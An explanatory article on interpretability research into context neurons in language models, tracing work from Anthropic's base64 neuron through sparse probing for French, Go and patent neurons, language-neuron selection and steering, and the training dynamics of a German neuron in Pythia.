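# Context neurons: finding units in language models that track the kind of text being read

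## 2022: The base64 neuron and the problem Nanda posed

A context neuron is a unit inside a language model that is active through most of a passage of one kind of text, such as French prose or Go code, and mostly inactive elsewhere. Researchers look for such units as part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain how a trained network produces its output by studying its internals. In June 2022, a team at the AI company Anthropic reported a neuron that seemed to track base64, a way of writing binary data as ordinary characters. That winter Neel Nanda, a member of the team, included finding more neurons of this type in a list of open problems for newcomers to the field.

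### Where a neuron sits in a language model

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers. For each token in its input, a transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. This vector starts as a representation of the token, and every layer adds something to it. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the vector into one score, or logit, for each token that could come next. A final step turns these scores into probabilities. Training lowers the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the token that actually follows.

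A layer has two parts. Attention moves information from earlier positions in the text to the current one, and without it no token could affect the prediction made at another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It takes the residual stream r at that position and passes it through a hidden layer, whose elements are the neurons. Each neuron adds this to the residual stream:

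w_out · Act(w_in · r)

Here w_in is a fixed vector, and the product w_in · r is a single number, large when r points the same way as w_in. The activation function Act lets positive numbers through and holds negative ones at or near zero. The result is the neuron's activation, which sets how much of a second fixed vector, w_out, the neuron adds to the stream. So a neuron in a model of this design detects one pattern and writes one vector, in varying amounts.

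Researchers call a property of the input that a model represents, such as "this is French", a feature. A neuron that responds to only one feature is monosemantic. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several features with no visible connection. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron in an image model that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws. The paper's favoured explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons by representing each feature with a combination of several neurons. Sharing neurons causes some interference, but most features are absent from most text, so two features that share neurons seldom occur together. If the hypothesis is right, a few important features may have their own neurons while the rest exist only as directions across many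 neurons. A model could therefore represent "this is base64" without having a base64 neuron.

### The neuron in the one-layer model

Base64 lets people put arbitrary data, such as an image or a cryptographic key, into places that accept only text, such as emails and web addresses. The encoder splits every three bytes (24 bits) into four groups of six bits and replaces each group with one of 64 characters: the capital and small letters, the ten digits and two symbols, usually + and /. The word "cat" becomes "Y2F0". A longer string looks like random letters in mixed case, and a model can rarely predict the next characters exactly. It can still lower its loss by detecting that it is inside such a string, because it can then assign almost no probability to the English words that would be likely in prose. It seldom can tell from one token alone, since a fragment like "ing" can occur in either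 sort of text, so it has to use evidence from earlier tokens.

Elhage and his co-authors had not set out to find base64. They wanted a transformer with neurons that people could understand, and they changed the activation function to get one. Their softmax linear unit, or SoLU, is

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

where softmax turns the inputs of all the neurons in the layer into positive shares that add up to one. Large values therefore suppress small ones. An input of (4, 0, 0, 0) comes through almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. A feature that sits on one neuron keeps its strength and a feature spread over many neurons loses most of it, which gives training a reason to line features up with neurons. By itself the change cost as much performance as making the model 30 to 50 percent smaller. An extra normalisation step after the SoLU, a LayerNorm, won the performance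 back.

To see whether the neurons had become easier to understand, members of the team spent a minute or two on each one, reading the texts on which it fired heavily without knowing which model it came from. They passed a neuron if a single rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest firings. In models of up to 40 layers, about 60 percent of the SoLU neurons passed, compared with 35 percent in ordinary models. At 64 layers the gap was smaller, with 42 percent of SoLU neurons passing and 33 percent of the others.

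The team found the base64 neuron in a one-layer model during the informal exploration that accompanied this test. Its maximum activating examples, the texts in the dataset on which it was most active, were base64 strings, and the team wrote that it "appears to fire precisely on text encoded in base 64". A one-layer model also allows a check that does not depend on example texts. Only the normalisation and the unembedding lie between the MLP and the logits, so the neuron can affect only the logits and, leaving the normalisation aside, does so in proportion to its activation. Multiplying w_out by the unembedding matrix gives the size of this effect for every token in the vocabulary. The neuron raised the logits of mixed-case fragments that rarely occur in words and lowered those of English words, so when it fired on base64 it made more base64 likely to follow.

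This is fairly good evidence that the neuron does something useful on base64, but much weaker evidence that it does nothing else. Elhage and colleagues did not report how many base64 tokens the neuron missed or how often it fired on other text. They did not ablate it (fix its activation at zero or an average value to measure how much worse the model performs), and they did not trace how attention supplied it with evidence. They acknowledged that they did not have much confidence in their reading of most neurons.

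In a note added after publication, they pointed out that top examples show only what a neuron responds to when it is strongly active. For another neuron, which seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", one author sorted about a thousand examples by hand, informally and without blinding, and found that many more of the weak activations came from unrelated text after the LayerNorm than before it. The team suspected that the LayerNorm was enlarging small activations that the SoLU had shrunk, and so letting superposed features back in. Anthropic's later work looked for features without changing the model's design. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) extracted them from a one-layer transformer with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as sums of learned directions.

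### Problem 9.6

Nanda began publishing his series of posts on open problems on 28 December 2022. Problem 9.6, in the part on what language models learn to represent, reads in full: "Look for examples of context neurons (eg base64)". He graded it A, his easiest grade, meant for problems that a beginner with some preparation could finish in a few days to two weeks, and starred it as one he found exciting. As of March 2026, the series' public tracker, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, lists no finished or current work on 9.6. The tracker relies on people to report their own work, so a missing entry is weak evidence that nobody has worked on the problem. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), for example, found a neuron for French only months after the series began.

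Nanda used "context neuron" to mean a neuron that activates on a range of text with some property in common, such as "is a newspaper headline" or "is a Python comment". His definition doesn't specify what the neuron does on other text, so a neuron that fired throughout both base64 and German would qualify, though few people would want to call it a base64 neuron. A stricter definition would also require the neuron to be mostly inactive elsewhere. This is harder to establish, and several other entries on the list are relevant to it.

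| Problem | Grade | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| 9.18 | A to B | Features of code and data formats, including base64, hexadecimal, HTML tags and the programming language in use |
| 9.28 | A to B | Families of neurons that do the same job for different languages or formats |
| 9.44 | B | Neurons that are mostly monosemantic over their whole range of activation |
| 9.55 | B | A neuron whose activation the current token does not much affect |

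B stands for a project of several weeks or more, and the tracker numbers these four entries one higher. Problem 9.55 comes closest to addressing the difference between context and vocabulary. A neuron that fires on typical base64 fragments wherever they occur would fire on most of a base64 string, so it would look much like a context neuron. One way to tell them apart is to put the same fragment in an English sentence and see whether the neuron still fires.

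The families in 9.28 come from the larger SoLU models, where Elhage's team found separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and others for the character "<" in Python, chat logs and HTML. Each of these neurons depends on context but fires on only one token, so none is a context neuron. The team also saw cases in which one neuron in a small model seemed to split into several in a larger one, such as a hexadecimal neuron that gave way to neurons for individual hexadecimal characters. The base64 feature may also be split across several neurons in a large model, which would complicate the search for a single base64 neuron.

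### From scattered evidence to a yes or no

Nanda used a feature he called is_python_code to explain why a network would have a neuron for a kind of text. Python has recognizable marks, such as the keywords "for", "while" and "yield" and a characteristic use of white space. Attention heads can look for these marks earlier in the text and add up the evidence at the current position. The total varies widely between passages, but text is nearly always either Python or something else. Once there is enough evidence, the model should therefore raise the scores of Python tokens by a set amount, and further evidence should change nothing.

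Attention alone is poorly suited to producing such a step, but the MLP can produce it. Suppose e is the amount of evidence and the activation function is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. One neuron computes ReLU(e − 1) and writes a "Python" vector into the residual stream, scaled by the result. A second computes ReLU(e − 2) and writes the same vector with a minus sign. The vector's total coefficient is zero while e is below 1, rises to 1 as e goes from 1 to 2, and then stays there. For example, evidence of 5 gives 4 − 3 = 1.

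Nanda listed these roles as things MLPs ought to be able to do, with little data to support the list. He also described how a model could track context without a context neuron. A neuron might fire only on the first token of a newspaper headline, and an attention head could then copy the "this is a headline" feature to each later token in the headline.

### How a polysemantic neuron can look clean

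Nanda's main warning was about the method that had found the base64 neuron. In his view, the SoLU experiments showed convincingly that neurons responded strongly to the features in their top examples, but much less convincingly that they responded only to those features. Bolukbasi and colleagues had already described this problem in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), a study of an earlier language model from Google. One BERT neuron looked monosemantic on every dataset they tried, but its apparent meaning changed with the dataset. Its top examples were about song lyrics in trivia questions, historical events and sentences that open with a date in Wikipedia, and people taking objects out of containers in books. The paper attributes the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's representations and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a small part of the range of possible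 sentences.

This could happen to a context neuron. Suppose one reaches an activation of 5 on base64, 2 on German and 1 on recipes. In a large sample of web pages, its top twenty examples will all be base64. If the base64 is removed from the sample, the top twenty will all be German, and the neuron will seem to respond only to German. Drawing examples from the full range of text the model trained on helps somewhat, but the strongest feature will still crowd out the others. The same paper also found the illusion in linear combinations of activations, so studying directions instead of neurons doesn't by itself avoid the problem.

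Nanda's remedy was to try to disprove one's own hypothesis. He suggested writing varied texts, some that should activate the neuron and some that should not, then deleting words, swapping tokens at random or cutting off the beginning to see how much of the text is needed to activate it. A hypothesis can be too broad or too narrow. For example, a supposed base64 neuron might respond to any random-looking string, including passwords and hexadecimal codes.

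Other tests measure the neuron's effect on the model's output. Its effect on the logits should favour the right tokens, at least in a final layer, and ablating it (or replacing its activation with the value from an unrelated text) should make predictions worse where the feature matters. If a program can recognise the property, as it can with formats such as base64, a regular expression or a code parser can label large amounts of text automatically for comparison with the activations. This comparison includes the weak activations and negative examples that a page of top examples leaves out.

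Nanda built Neuroscope, a website that makes neurons easy to browse, with a page for every neuron in a range of small models showing the twenty texts that most activate it. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) reports that Neuroscope has not kept up with newer models. OpenAI's Neuron viewer, part of a toolkit for small models such as GPT-2 small, also shows examples from lower activation ranges and tentative explanations written by GPT-4. Neuronpedia is a large platform mainly for features from sparse autoencoders.

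None of these deals with a change in the neurons themselves. Many recent models use gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the residual stream:

w_out · Swish(w_gate · r) · (w_in · r)

Swish is a smooth relative of ReLU that dips slightly below zero for negative inputs. Each reading can be positive or negative, which gives four sign combinations, and a neuron may behave differently in each. GLUScope, released in February 2026, shows top examples separately for each combination and has prepared pages for a few neurons of the open model OLMo-7B. In one of these neurons, Gerstner and Schütze found a clear pattern only when both readings were negative. The neuron then fired where "again" was a likely next word, such as after "once". Those activations never exceeded 1.58, while the neuron's extremes elsewhere were 3.48 and −5.12, so a browser that ranked texts by activation alone would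 have missed them.

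## 2023: The French neuron and the search by sparse probing

In May 2023, Gurnee and colleagues, with Nanda as a supervisor, picked a property of the text, such as "this is French", and looked for the neuron that best predicted it. Researchers had usually picked a neuron first and then guessed what it responded to. The new method, sparse probing, found neurons for French, for code in the programming language Go, and for patents. Later studies selected language neurons in larger models and tested whether changing them alters the language a model writes in or improves its performance.

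### From labelled text to a single neuron

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input and predicts a property of the text. An ordinary probe can use every neuron in a layer, so its success reveals little about any one of them. A k-sparse probe can use only k neurons. With k = 1, it amounts to a threshold on one neuron's activation, and the best such probe uses the neuron that best separates French from other text.

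The team studied seven models from the Pythia family, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the same large text collection, the Pile. The smallest has 70 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 12,288 neurons. The largest has 6.9 billion parameters and 524,288 neurons. For context features, the search went as follows:

1. Collect passages of up to 512 tokens with known labels. Proceedings of the European Parliament, known as Europarl, supplied nine human languages. Files from the code-sharing site GitHub supplied nine computer languages, which a program identified automatically. Nine parts of the Pile, including Wikipedia and US patent documents, supplied labels for the source of a text.
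2. Run the model on each passage and average each neuron's activation over the tokens.
3. Shortlist the neurons whose averages differ most between, say, French passages and the rest, and train sparse probes on them.
4. Score the probes on passages that played no part in their training.

Averaging a neuron's activations over a passage gives a single number, which hides where in the passage the neuron fired. A neuron that responded only to French nouns would also have a high average on French text. To rule this out, the team recorded token-by-token activations for the neurons they had found.

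### Why French might get its own neuron

Gurnee and colleagues expected context features to be among the few that escape superposition. They contrasted these features with two-word phrases, which can share neurons without interfering because no two occur at the same token. A token can complete "social security" or "prime factors", but not both. In the early layers, the team did find neurons that responded to many unrelated phrases.

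French is different because it applies to a whole passage, so it occurs together with the other features of each token. A neuron shared between French and another common feature would often have to represent both at once. As with Python, the evidence builds up from many small clues, so a model may represent French as a matter of degree. A medium activation could then mean either weak evidence of French or strong evidence of the other feature. Because the language of a text affects nearly every prediction, a model could benefit from avoiding this confusion by using a separate neuron for French.

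The argument makes dedicated neurons plausible but doesn't guarantee them. The paper acknowledges that even an important feature might share its neuron with a rare feature that seldom occurs alongside it.

### The French, Go and patent neurons

The neurons that the probes picked out were active almost exclusively in the expected context. The Go neuron, in the model with 1 billion parameters, gives the clearest evidence that they respond to more than vocabulary. It fired on the keyword "return" only in Go code, though many programming languages use that keyword. The patent neuron responded to documents from the US Patent Office, so context neurons aren't limited to languages. The paper shows 21 more examples, for human languages in the smallest model, computer languages in the 1-billion-parameter model and sources of text in the largest.

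Such neurons probably help a model distinguish identical tokens that call for different continuations. For example, what follows "return" in Go differs from what follows it in Python.

The labels are only approximate. The French neuron also fired outside French text, on French names and other tokens strongly associated with France. Many of the code neurons stopped firing in comments, the ordinary-language notes that programmers leave in code. The team also warned that the Europarl passages are similar in style and subject, so a probe could be detecting those similarities instead of the language.

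### What a high score leaves open

Gurnee and colleagues rated their probes by precision, recall and F1 score. For a French probe, precision is the share of the passages it labels French that really are French. Recall is the share of all French passages that it labels French. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision depends on how common French is in the test data. Suppose a neuron fires on 95 percent of French tokens and 5 percent of all other tokens.

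| Share of French in the test | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 2 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1 token in 9 | 70% | 95% | 81% |
| 1 token in 1,000 | 1.9% | 95% | 3.7% |

In the last row, one of the 1,000 tokens is French, and the neuron fires on it 95 percent of the time. It also fires on about 50 of the other 999, so fewer than 2 percent of its firings are on French. The neuron is the same in all three rows. The Europarl test resembles the middle row because French was one of its nine languages.

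The result also depends on which other texts are in the test, as it does with top examples. If the test contains only parliamentary speeches, it can't show whether the neuron also responds to recipes. A high F1 score therefore shows that a neuron separates French from the other texts in the test, but not that it responds only to French.

The team had this problem with a neuron for the titles of scientific papers. It had an F1 score above 0.95, but less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. The French neuron appeared to be monosemantic, but proving it would require an exact definition of French and a search through billions of tokens for rare exceptions. The team wrote that conclusive statements about monosemanticity "remain methodologically out of reach".

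### Removing one neuron

The team also ablated these neurons by setting one at a time to zero. In the 70-million-parameter model, removing a single neuron raised the loss on French passages by 8 percent on average, while loss in other contexts hardly changed. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, removing one neuron raised the loss by only 0.2 percent.

These two figures may not be comparable. The paper doesn't specify which kind of text the 0.2 percent refers to, and its examples from the largest model are neurons for sources of text, not for languages. If the fall is real, one possible reason is that the larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, so each may contribute less. Other neurons may also carry the same information as the missing neuron and make up for its absence. Or the larger model may have split a broad feature into narrower ones. The paper suggests this for text in capitals,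 where a large model could have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python and shouting on the internet.

The fall doesn't show that the larger model represents French less well, or that its neurons are less specific. A neuron can be active only on French and still be dispensable. Removing neurons in groups would help distinguish these explanations, and later studies of language neurons have mostly worked with groups.

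### Selecting language neurons in larger models

Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced the selection rule that many later studies use. For each neuron, it measures how often the activation is above zero on text in each language. It then scales these rates so that they add up to one and computes their entropy:

LAPE = −Σ p_k log p_k

Here p_k is the share belonging to language k, and LAPE stands for language activation probability entropy. The entropy is low when one or two languages account for most of the neuron's activity. A neuron active on 60 percent of French tokens and 1 percent of tokens in each of six other languages has an entropy of about 0.47, compared with 1.95 for a neuron equally active in all seven.

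Tang's team kept the 1 percent of neurons with the lowest entropy, provided they were active often enough in at least one language. In Meta's LLaMA-2 70B, a neuron had to be active on more than 51.5 percent of the tokens in that language. The rule selected about 23,000 of the model's 2.29 million neurons.

When the team set one language's neurons to zero, the model's performance usually dropped most in that language, but it also dropped in related languages. GPT-4 graded the model's answers to open questions on a scale from 1 to 10. The average for French fell from 4.19 to 2.50 without the French neurons, and to 2.57 without the Spanish ones. With random neurons removed, it was 4.22.

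Low entropy is a looser standard than the strict definition of a context neuron. A neuron can meet it while staying inactive on nearly half the tokens of its language. The comparison also covers only the chosen languages, so it doesn't show how the neuron behaves on code or other languages.

The rule has another weakness in models with gated neurons. It uses only the gate value, which passes through the activation function, and counts every negative value as inactive. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the full distributions of gate values for every pair of languages by computing the area they share. A neuron counts as French if its distribution on French overlaps little with its distribution on each other language.

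In Llama-3.1-8B, a newer Meta model, this method selected 2,972 single-language neurons, compared with 4,587 for the entropy rule. The researchers then replaced each neuron's activation with its average on the other languages. On Wikipedia text, this did 4.9 times as much damage per neuron to the model's performance in the intended language as it did with the entropy rule's neurons, and almost none to its performance in the others. Shifting randomly chosen neurons by equally large amounts, relative to each neuron's normal variation, had about 1 percent of the effect, so the damage depended on which neurons the researchers changed, not on the size of the change.

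The entropy rule misses some English neurons. Replacing the ones it selected did not measurably harm the model's English, and 63 to 72 percent of the English neurons that the new method found had a negative average activation on English text. Not all the neurons that the new method selects are context neurons in the strict sense, because some are active in every language and only reach a different level in one. Few neurons were specific to Chinese. Of those that the method linked to Chinese, 93 percent were shared by a group of languages, most often Chinese and Japanese.

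*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) identifies neurons that move a model's internal state between regions for different languages. Many of these neurons are not specific to one language.

### Changing the output language

Tang's team also tried to stop LLaMA-2 from answering in a different language from the question, which was a common fault. They raised the activations of the neurons for the question's language to their average for that language. The share of answers in the right language rose from 40 to 99 percent for Indonesian and from 73 to 90 percent for French.

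Making a model answer in a different language from the question is harder. In *Language Arithmetics*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B six simple questions in 21 languages. They switched off the neurons for the question's language and added the target language's average activations to the neurons for that language. With the largest set of neurons, the model answered in the target language 55 percent of the time. Languages that were probably rare in the training data were harder to produce.

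Rahmanisa, Andrylie and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons*, reported an average success rate of over 90 percent, but they used a more lenient measure. They counted a success whenever the answer in the target language became more likely relative to the answer in the original language, even if the latter remained more likely.

*CLaS-Bench* (2026) compares several ways of steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into 32 languages. Its score combines how often the answer is in the target language with how relevant it is to the question. Steering with language neurons chosen by entropy scored 80.1 out of 100, compared with about 67 for instructing the model to use the language. The best method scored 84.5 by adding a direction to the residual stream instead of changing individual neurons. The direction was the model's average state in the target language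 minus its average state in the source language. The gap between these two steering methods was much wider for some languages, such as Danish, where neurons scored 53.7 and directions scored 90.1.

*Steering the Language Axis* (Srivastav, 2026) also found directions that reliably switched the output from English to Chinese or Spanish, in tests that included two small models. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect. Removing the language signal made the output revert to English whatever the prompt. These results show that a model's choice of language can be controlled without first finding a context neuron.

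They don't show that individual neurons are unimportant. In *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models*, changing the English neurons chosen by entropy switched other languages to English 97 percent of the time, but switched English to another language only 1 percent of the time. Changing the neurons with negative averages on English switched English to another language 75 percent of the time. The fact that changing a set of neurons can switch a model to English is therefore poor evidence that the set includes everything the model uses to stay in English.

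### Whether the neurons help with tasks

If language neurons hold a model's skill in a language, strengthening them might improve the model's performance in its weaker languages. Mondal, Sen and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 and Mistral Nemo in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2025). They trained the models on English examples of a task, then tested them in other languages while setting the target language's neurons to fixed values, such as their average.

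On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the average setting changed Llama's accuracy from 70.0 to 70.4 percent in Urdu and from 80.5 to 79.5 percent in Vietnamese. Fine-tuning the language neurons didn't help either, and gave results similar to fine-tuning random neurons.

The result could depend heavily on which neurons were chosen. On questions about a passage in Chinese, Llama gave exactly the right answer 56 percent of the time. Setting the neurons chosen by entropy to their average values cut this to 10 percent, while doing the same to neurons chosen by another rule raised it to 61 percent. The two rules selected largely different neurons. Mondal's team suspected that many of the neurons were polysemantic and also carried information needed for the task, which the fixed values erased.

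Gurgurov and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with the same two model families. They reported modest gains on some tasks, including gains of up to 10 percent in translation, and no change on others. The results may differ partly because they added to the neurons' activations instead of overwriting them, which preserves more of the information already there, and because they didn't first train the models on the task in English.

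Rahmanisa and colleagues' results suggest that any general benefit is small. Across six models, strengthening a language's own neurons raised average accuracy on a knowledge test by 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points. On two tests of common-sense reasoning, the change ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 1.3. Strengthening another language's neurons lowered average accuracy on the reasoning tests by 1.4 to 7.2 points.

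Disrupting the neurons has a clearer effect. In the paper that introduced the distribution-based method, replacing the activations of a language's neurons in Llama-3.1-8B with their averages on other languages lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems by 9.4 points in that language and 0.2 points in the others. A model can thus depend on these neurons for a task even if making them more active doesn't improve its performance.

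## 2023 to 2025: What a context neuron does and how it reads the text

Removing a neuron shows whether a model depends on it, but not what the neuron contributes. *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (Quirke, Heindrich, Gurnee and Nanda, November 2023) traced the effects of one German neuron through the later layers of its model and during training. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) showed how neurons in the first layer of another model combine evidence from the preceding text.

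### Two routes to the prediction

The German neuron, L3N669, is neuron 669 in layer 3 of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model. Quirke's team found it by using a one-neuron probe on equal amounts of German and English text from the European Parliament. The neuron separated the two languages with an F1 score of 0.97. The test included only these two languages, so the neuron might also respond to others, such as Dutch.

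To measure the neuron's importance, the team used mean ablation. They fixed its activation at its average on English text, ran the model on German text, and recorded how much the loss rose. Later parts of a model may rely on a neuron's usual level as a constant, which setting the neuron to zero would remove. Using the English average keeps that constant and removes only the variation that could signal German. In the fully trained model, ablation raised the loss on German text by more than 10 percent.

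A neuron can affect the output in two ways. Its direct effect comes from the vector it adds to the residual stream, which passes straight to the unembedding and changes the logits. Its indirect effect comes from later layers, which read the changed stream and write something different themselves. The team separated the two as follows:

1. For the direct effect, run the model normally and store the activations of all later layers. Run it again with the neuron ablated, but insert the stored activations, so that the later layers behave as if the neuron were intact.
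2. For the indirect effect, do the reverse. Store the later layers' activations from a run with the neuron ablated, then insert them into a run with the neuron intact.

Both effects were large. To see which tokens the neuron directly makes more likely, the team multiplied its output vector by the unembedding matrix, as Elhage's team had done for the base64 neuron. They compared 188 tokens common in German with 188 common in English, leaving out numbers, punctuation and tokens common in both. The neuron strongly raised the logits of the German tokens and hardly changed those of the English ones. Part of its effect is therefore simply to make frequent German tokens more likely, whatever the sentence is about.

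### Contextual n-grams

The indirect effect is more specific. The team found neurons in later layers that respond to the start of a common German token sequence and raise the logit of the token that completes it, but only if L3N669 is active. The team named these sequences contextual n-grams, an n-gram being a sequence of n tokens.

A simplified neuron shows how such a condition could work. Suppose the model has to predict "Herren" after "Damen und" (the German for "ladies and gentlemen"). Let a and b equal 1 if the neuron detects "Damen" and "und", and let g equal 1 if L3N669 signals German. A neuron that computes

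ReLU(a + b + g − 2.5)

fires only when all three are present. One that computes ReLU(a + b − 1.5) would complete the phrase without checking the language. In the real model, single neurons don't correspond neatly to single sequences.

To find examples, the team looked for places in German text where the intact model predicted the next token well and ablating L3N669 made the prediction much worse, mostly through its effect on later layers. They then tested each three-token sequence, or trigram, after 20 tokens drawn at random from the 100 most frequent in German. The model could still complete these trigrams after a meaningless string, so it can't have needed the original sentence.

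Ablating the neuron more than doubled the loss on the 189 trigrams the team kept. This figure doesn't apply to German trigrams in general, because the team chose these for their dependence on the neuron. The team also didn't establish that contextual n-grams account for the neuron's whole indirect effect.

### A neuron that the model learned before using it

EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints, or saved copies from different points in training, for each model described in *Pythia* (2023). Quirke's team could use these to repeat their measurements throughout training.

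| Checkpoint | What the team found |
|---|---|
| About 10 | The model learns nearly all the German trigrams, and many neurons begin to separate German from English |
| 10 to 15 | Most of these neurons stop doing so |
| 13 | L3N669 reaches an F1 score of 0.9 |
| 20 | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German text by 0.4 percent |
| 30 | L3N669 reaches 0.97; until about now, ablating it has hardly affected the trigrams |
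| 100 | Ablating L3N669 raises the loss on German text by more than 10 percent |

Of the model's 12,288 neurons, 229 had an F1 score of at least 0.85 at some checkpoint. Ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language. Sparse probing at checkpoint 10 would therefore have found many accurate German neurons that the model barely used.

The team ablated these neurons one at a time, so the effects could be small partly because the neurons were redundant. If so, L3N669 could have become more important as the others disappeared. This can't be the whole explanation, because most of the others had disappeared by checkpoint 15 and the effect of removing L3N669 kept growing long afterwards.

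The choice of trigrams could also exaggerate the growth. If a model's reliance on the neuron varies from one trigram to another, picking the trigrams where it is greatest guarantees a high figure for the model used to pick them. But the rise from 0.4 to more than 10 percent was measured on ordinary German text, which the team did not select this way.

The reason the short-lived neurons form is unknown. Quirke and colleagues compared them with neurons in image classifiers that respond to one class of object, which also appear early in training and later fade. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, found a similar decline in BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model. They trained a classifier to identify the language from a layer's internal state at one token. After 1,000 steps of BLOOM's training, the classifier did well at every layer. After 400,000, its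 accuracy had dropped to 57 percent in the first layer and was lower in the middle layers than in the last ones.

Riemenschneider and Frank suggest that the model at first represents each language separately and later shares representations between languages to save space. This could explain why a model loses some language detectors. However, the decline in BLOOM became clear only after step 100,000, whereas most of the Pythia neurons disappeared almost as soon as they formed. The BLOOM classifier also took whole layers as input, so it doesn't show what happened to individual neurons.

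### The puzzle of the second-order circuit

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a model that perform a task together. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, one circuit detected German and others completed German trigrams. Each was useful by itself, and the model connected them only later. Quirke and colleagues call the result a second-order circuit, one that forms gradually from existing circuits.

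The workshop abstract of *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* uses the term "hierarchical feature" and describes the German neuron as forming gradually. According to the full paper, the neuron forms mostly in the abrupt early phase, then improves steadily until checkpoint 30. In both versions, its connection to the n-grams forms slowly.

The model's loss on the trigrams fell sharply around checkpoint 10 and then barely improved, while its dependence on L3N669 for the same trigrams kept rising. This is puzzling because gradient descent changes a model in ways that lower the loss, and the connection brought no visible benefit.

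The team guesses that the German signal reduces interference. A model probably stores its many rare n-grams in superposition, so unrelated text can partly activate the neurons for a German sequence. In the simplified example, suppose an English passage contains one matching token, worth 1, and interference from other features adds 0.6. The total of 1.6 wrongly activates the neuron without the language check, which has a threshold of 1.5, but not the neuron with the check, which has a threshold of 2.5. On the German phrase itself, both neurons output 0.5.

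Quirke and colleagues offered this only as speculation. If it is right, the benefit would appear as slightly better predictions on other text, not in a test on German trigrams. One could test the idea by measuring whether the n-gram neurons wrongly fire on English less often as the connection strengthens.

Their results also complicate the quantization model of learning, which holds that every capability breaks down into pieces that a model learns abruptly. The second-order circuit formed slowly, but it didn't lower the loss, so it may not count as a capability under this hypothesis. The abrupt phase around checkpoint 10 is also uncertain evidence, because the model's predictions of English and German improved rapidly at the same time. The team suspected that this was partly an effect of learning-rate warm-up, in which training starts with very small steps that are then increased.

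The early learning of trigrams fits a wider pattern. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints, including some from models that aren't transformers. The models' predictions first came to resemble the frequencies of single words, then of two-word sequences, then of longer ones. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of warm-up, and its test text was all English.

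### Stable behaviour, changing parts

Quirke and colleagues studied one neuron in one small model. Two studies from late 2026 found related patterns in larger models, though neither concerned context neurons. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) examined subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "is" after "the key to the cabinet" and "are" after "the keys to the cabinet". The study used a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and ten separately trained versions of a 410-million-parameter Pythia model.

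All of these models had learned agreement by training step 2,000 of 143,000, but the circuit behind it kept changing. In the 1-billion-parameter model, two attention heads carried the information early in training and a different head did so later. The number of neurons needed to account for at least half of the behaviour usually shrank, but many of the important neurons stayed the same, and some began to pass their information to a different head.

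*Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) found that a model's reliance on certain neurons grew during training, as it did with L3N669. Wilam studied OpenCoder-1.5B, a model trained on code, using 16 Python constructs whose grammar fixes a later token, such as the colon in a "for" loop. The model's loss on these tokens stopped improving within the first 4 percent of training. Wilam removed the 5 percent of neurons that responded most strongly to each construct and compared the damage with that from removing random neurons. The extra loss was 0.06 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) after 4 billion training tokens, 0.25 after 84 billion and 0.40 after 2 trillion.

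L3N669 kept its role through most of training, but the neurons in OpenCoder did not. In the final model, removing the set identified at 84 billion tokens did no clearly greater damage than removing a random set. Of five possible causes, Wilam found most support for the idea that many sets of neurons can do the same job and training drifts among them. Such drift could explain why a model rearranges itself without improving, but it explains less well why reliance grew in one direction in both studies.

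Other neurons are much more durable. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracks "universal" neurons, which recur in separately trained copies of a model. In the later layers, more than 90 percent of them remained universal between consecutive measurements taken 100,000 steps apart. The first measurement was at step 100,000, so the results provide little evidence about neurons that appear and vanish early in training.

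### How first-layer neurons gather evidence

Quirke's team examined what L3N669 does with the information that a text is German, but not how that information reaches it. Gibson's paper addresses this earlier step in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, which OpenAI released in 2019. Attention in that layer reads the tokens before any other layer has altered them.

An attention head gives every token up to the current one a weight, and the weights add up to one. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the weight on token x_i at position i is approximately

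pos_i · content(x_i) / Σ_j pos_j · content(x_j)

Here pos_i is the weight the head would give position i if all the tokens were identical, and content(x_i) adjusts that weight for the actual token. The formula is awkward because its denominator sums over all the tokens, so changing one token changes the weight on every other.

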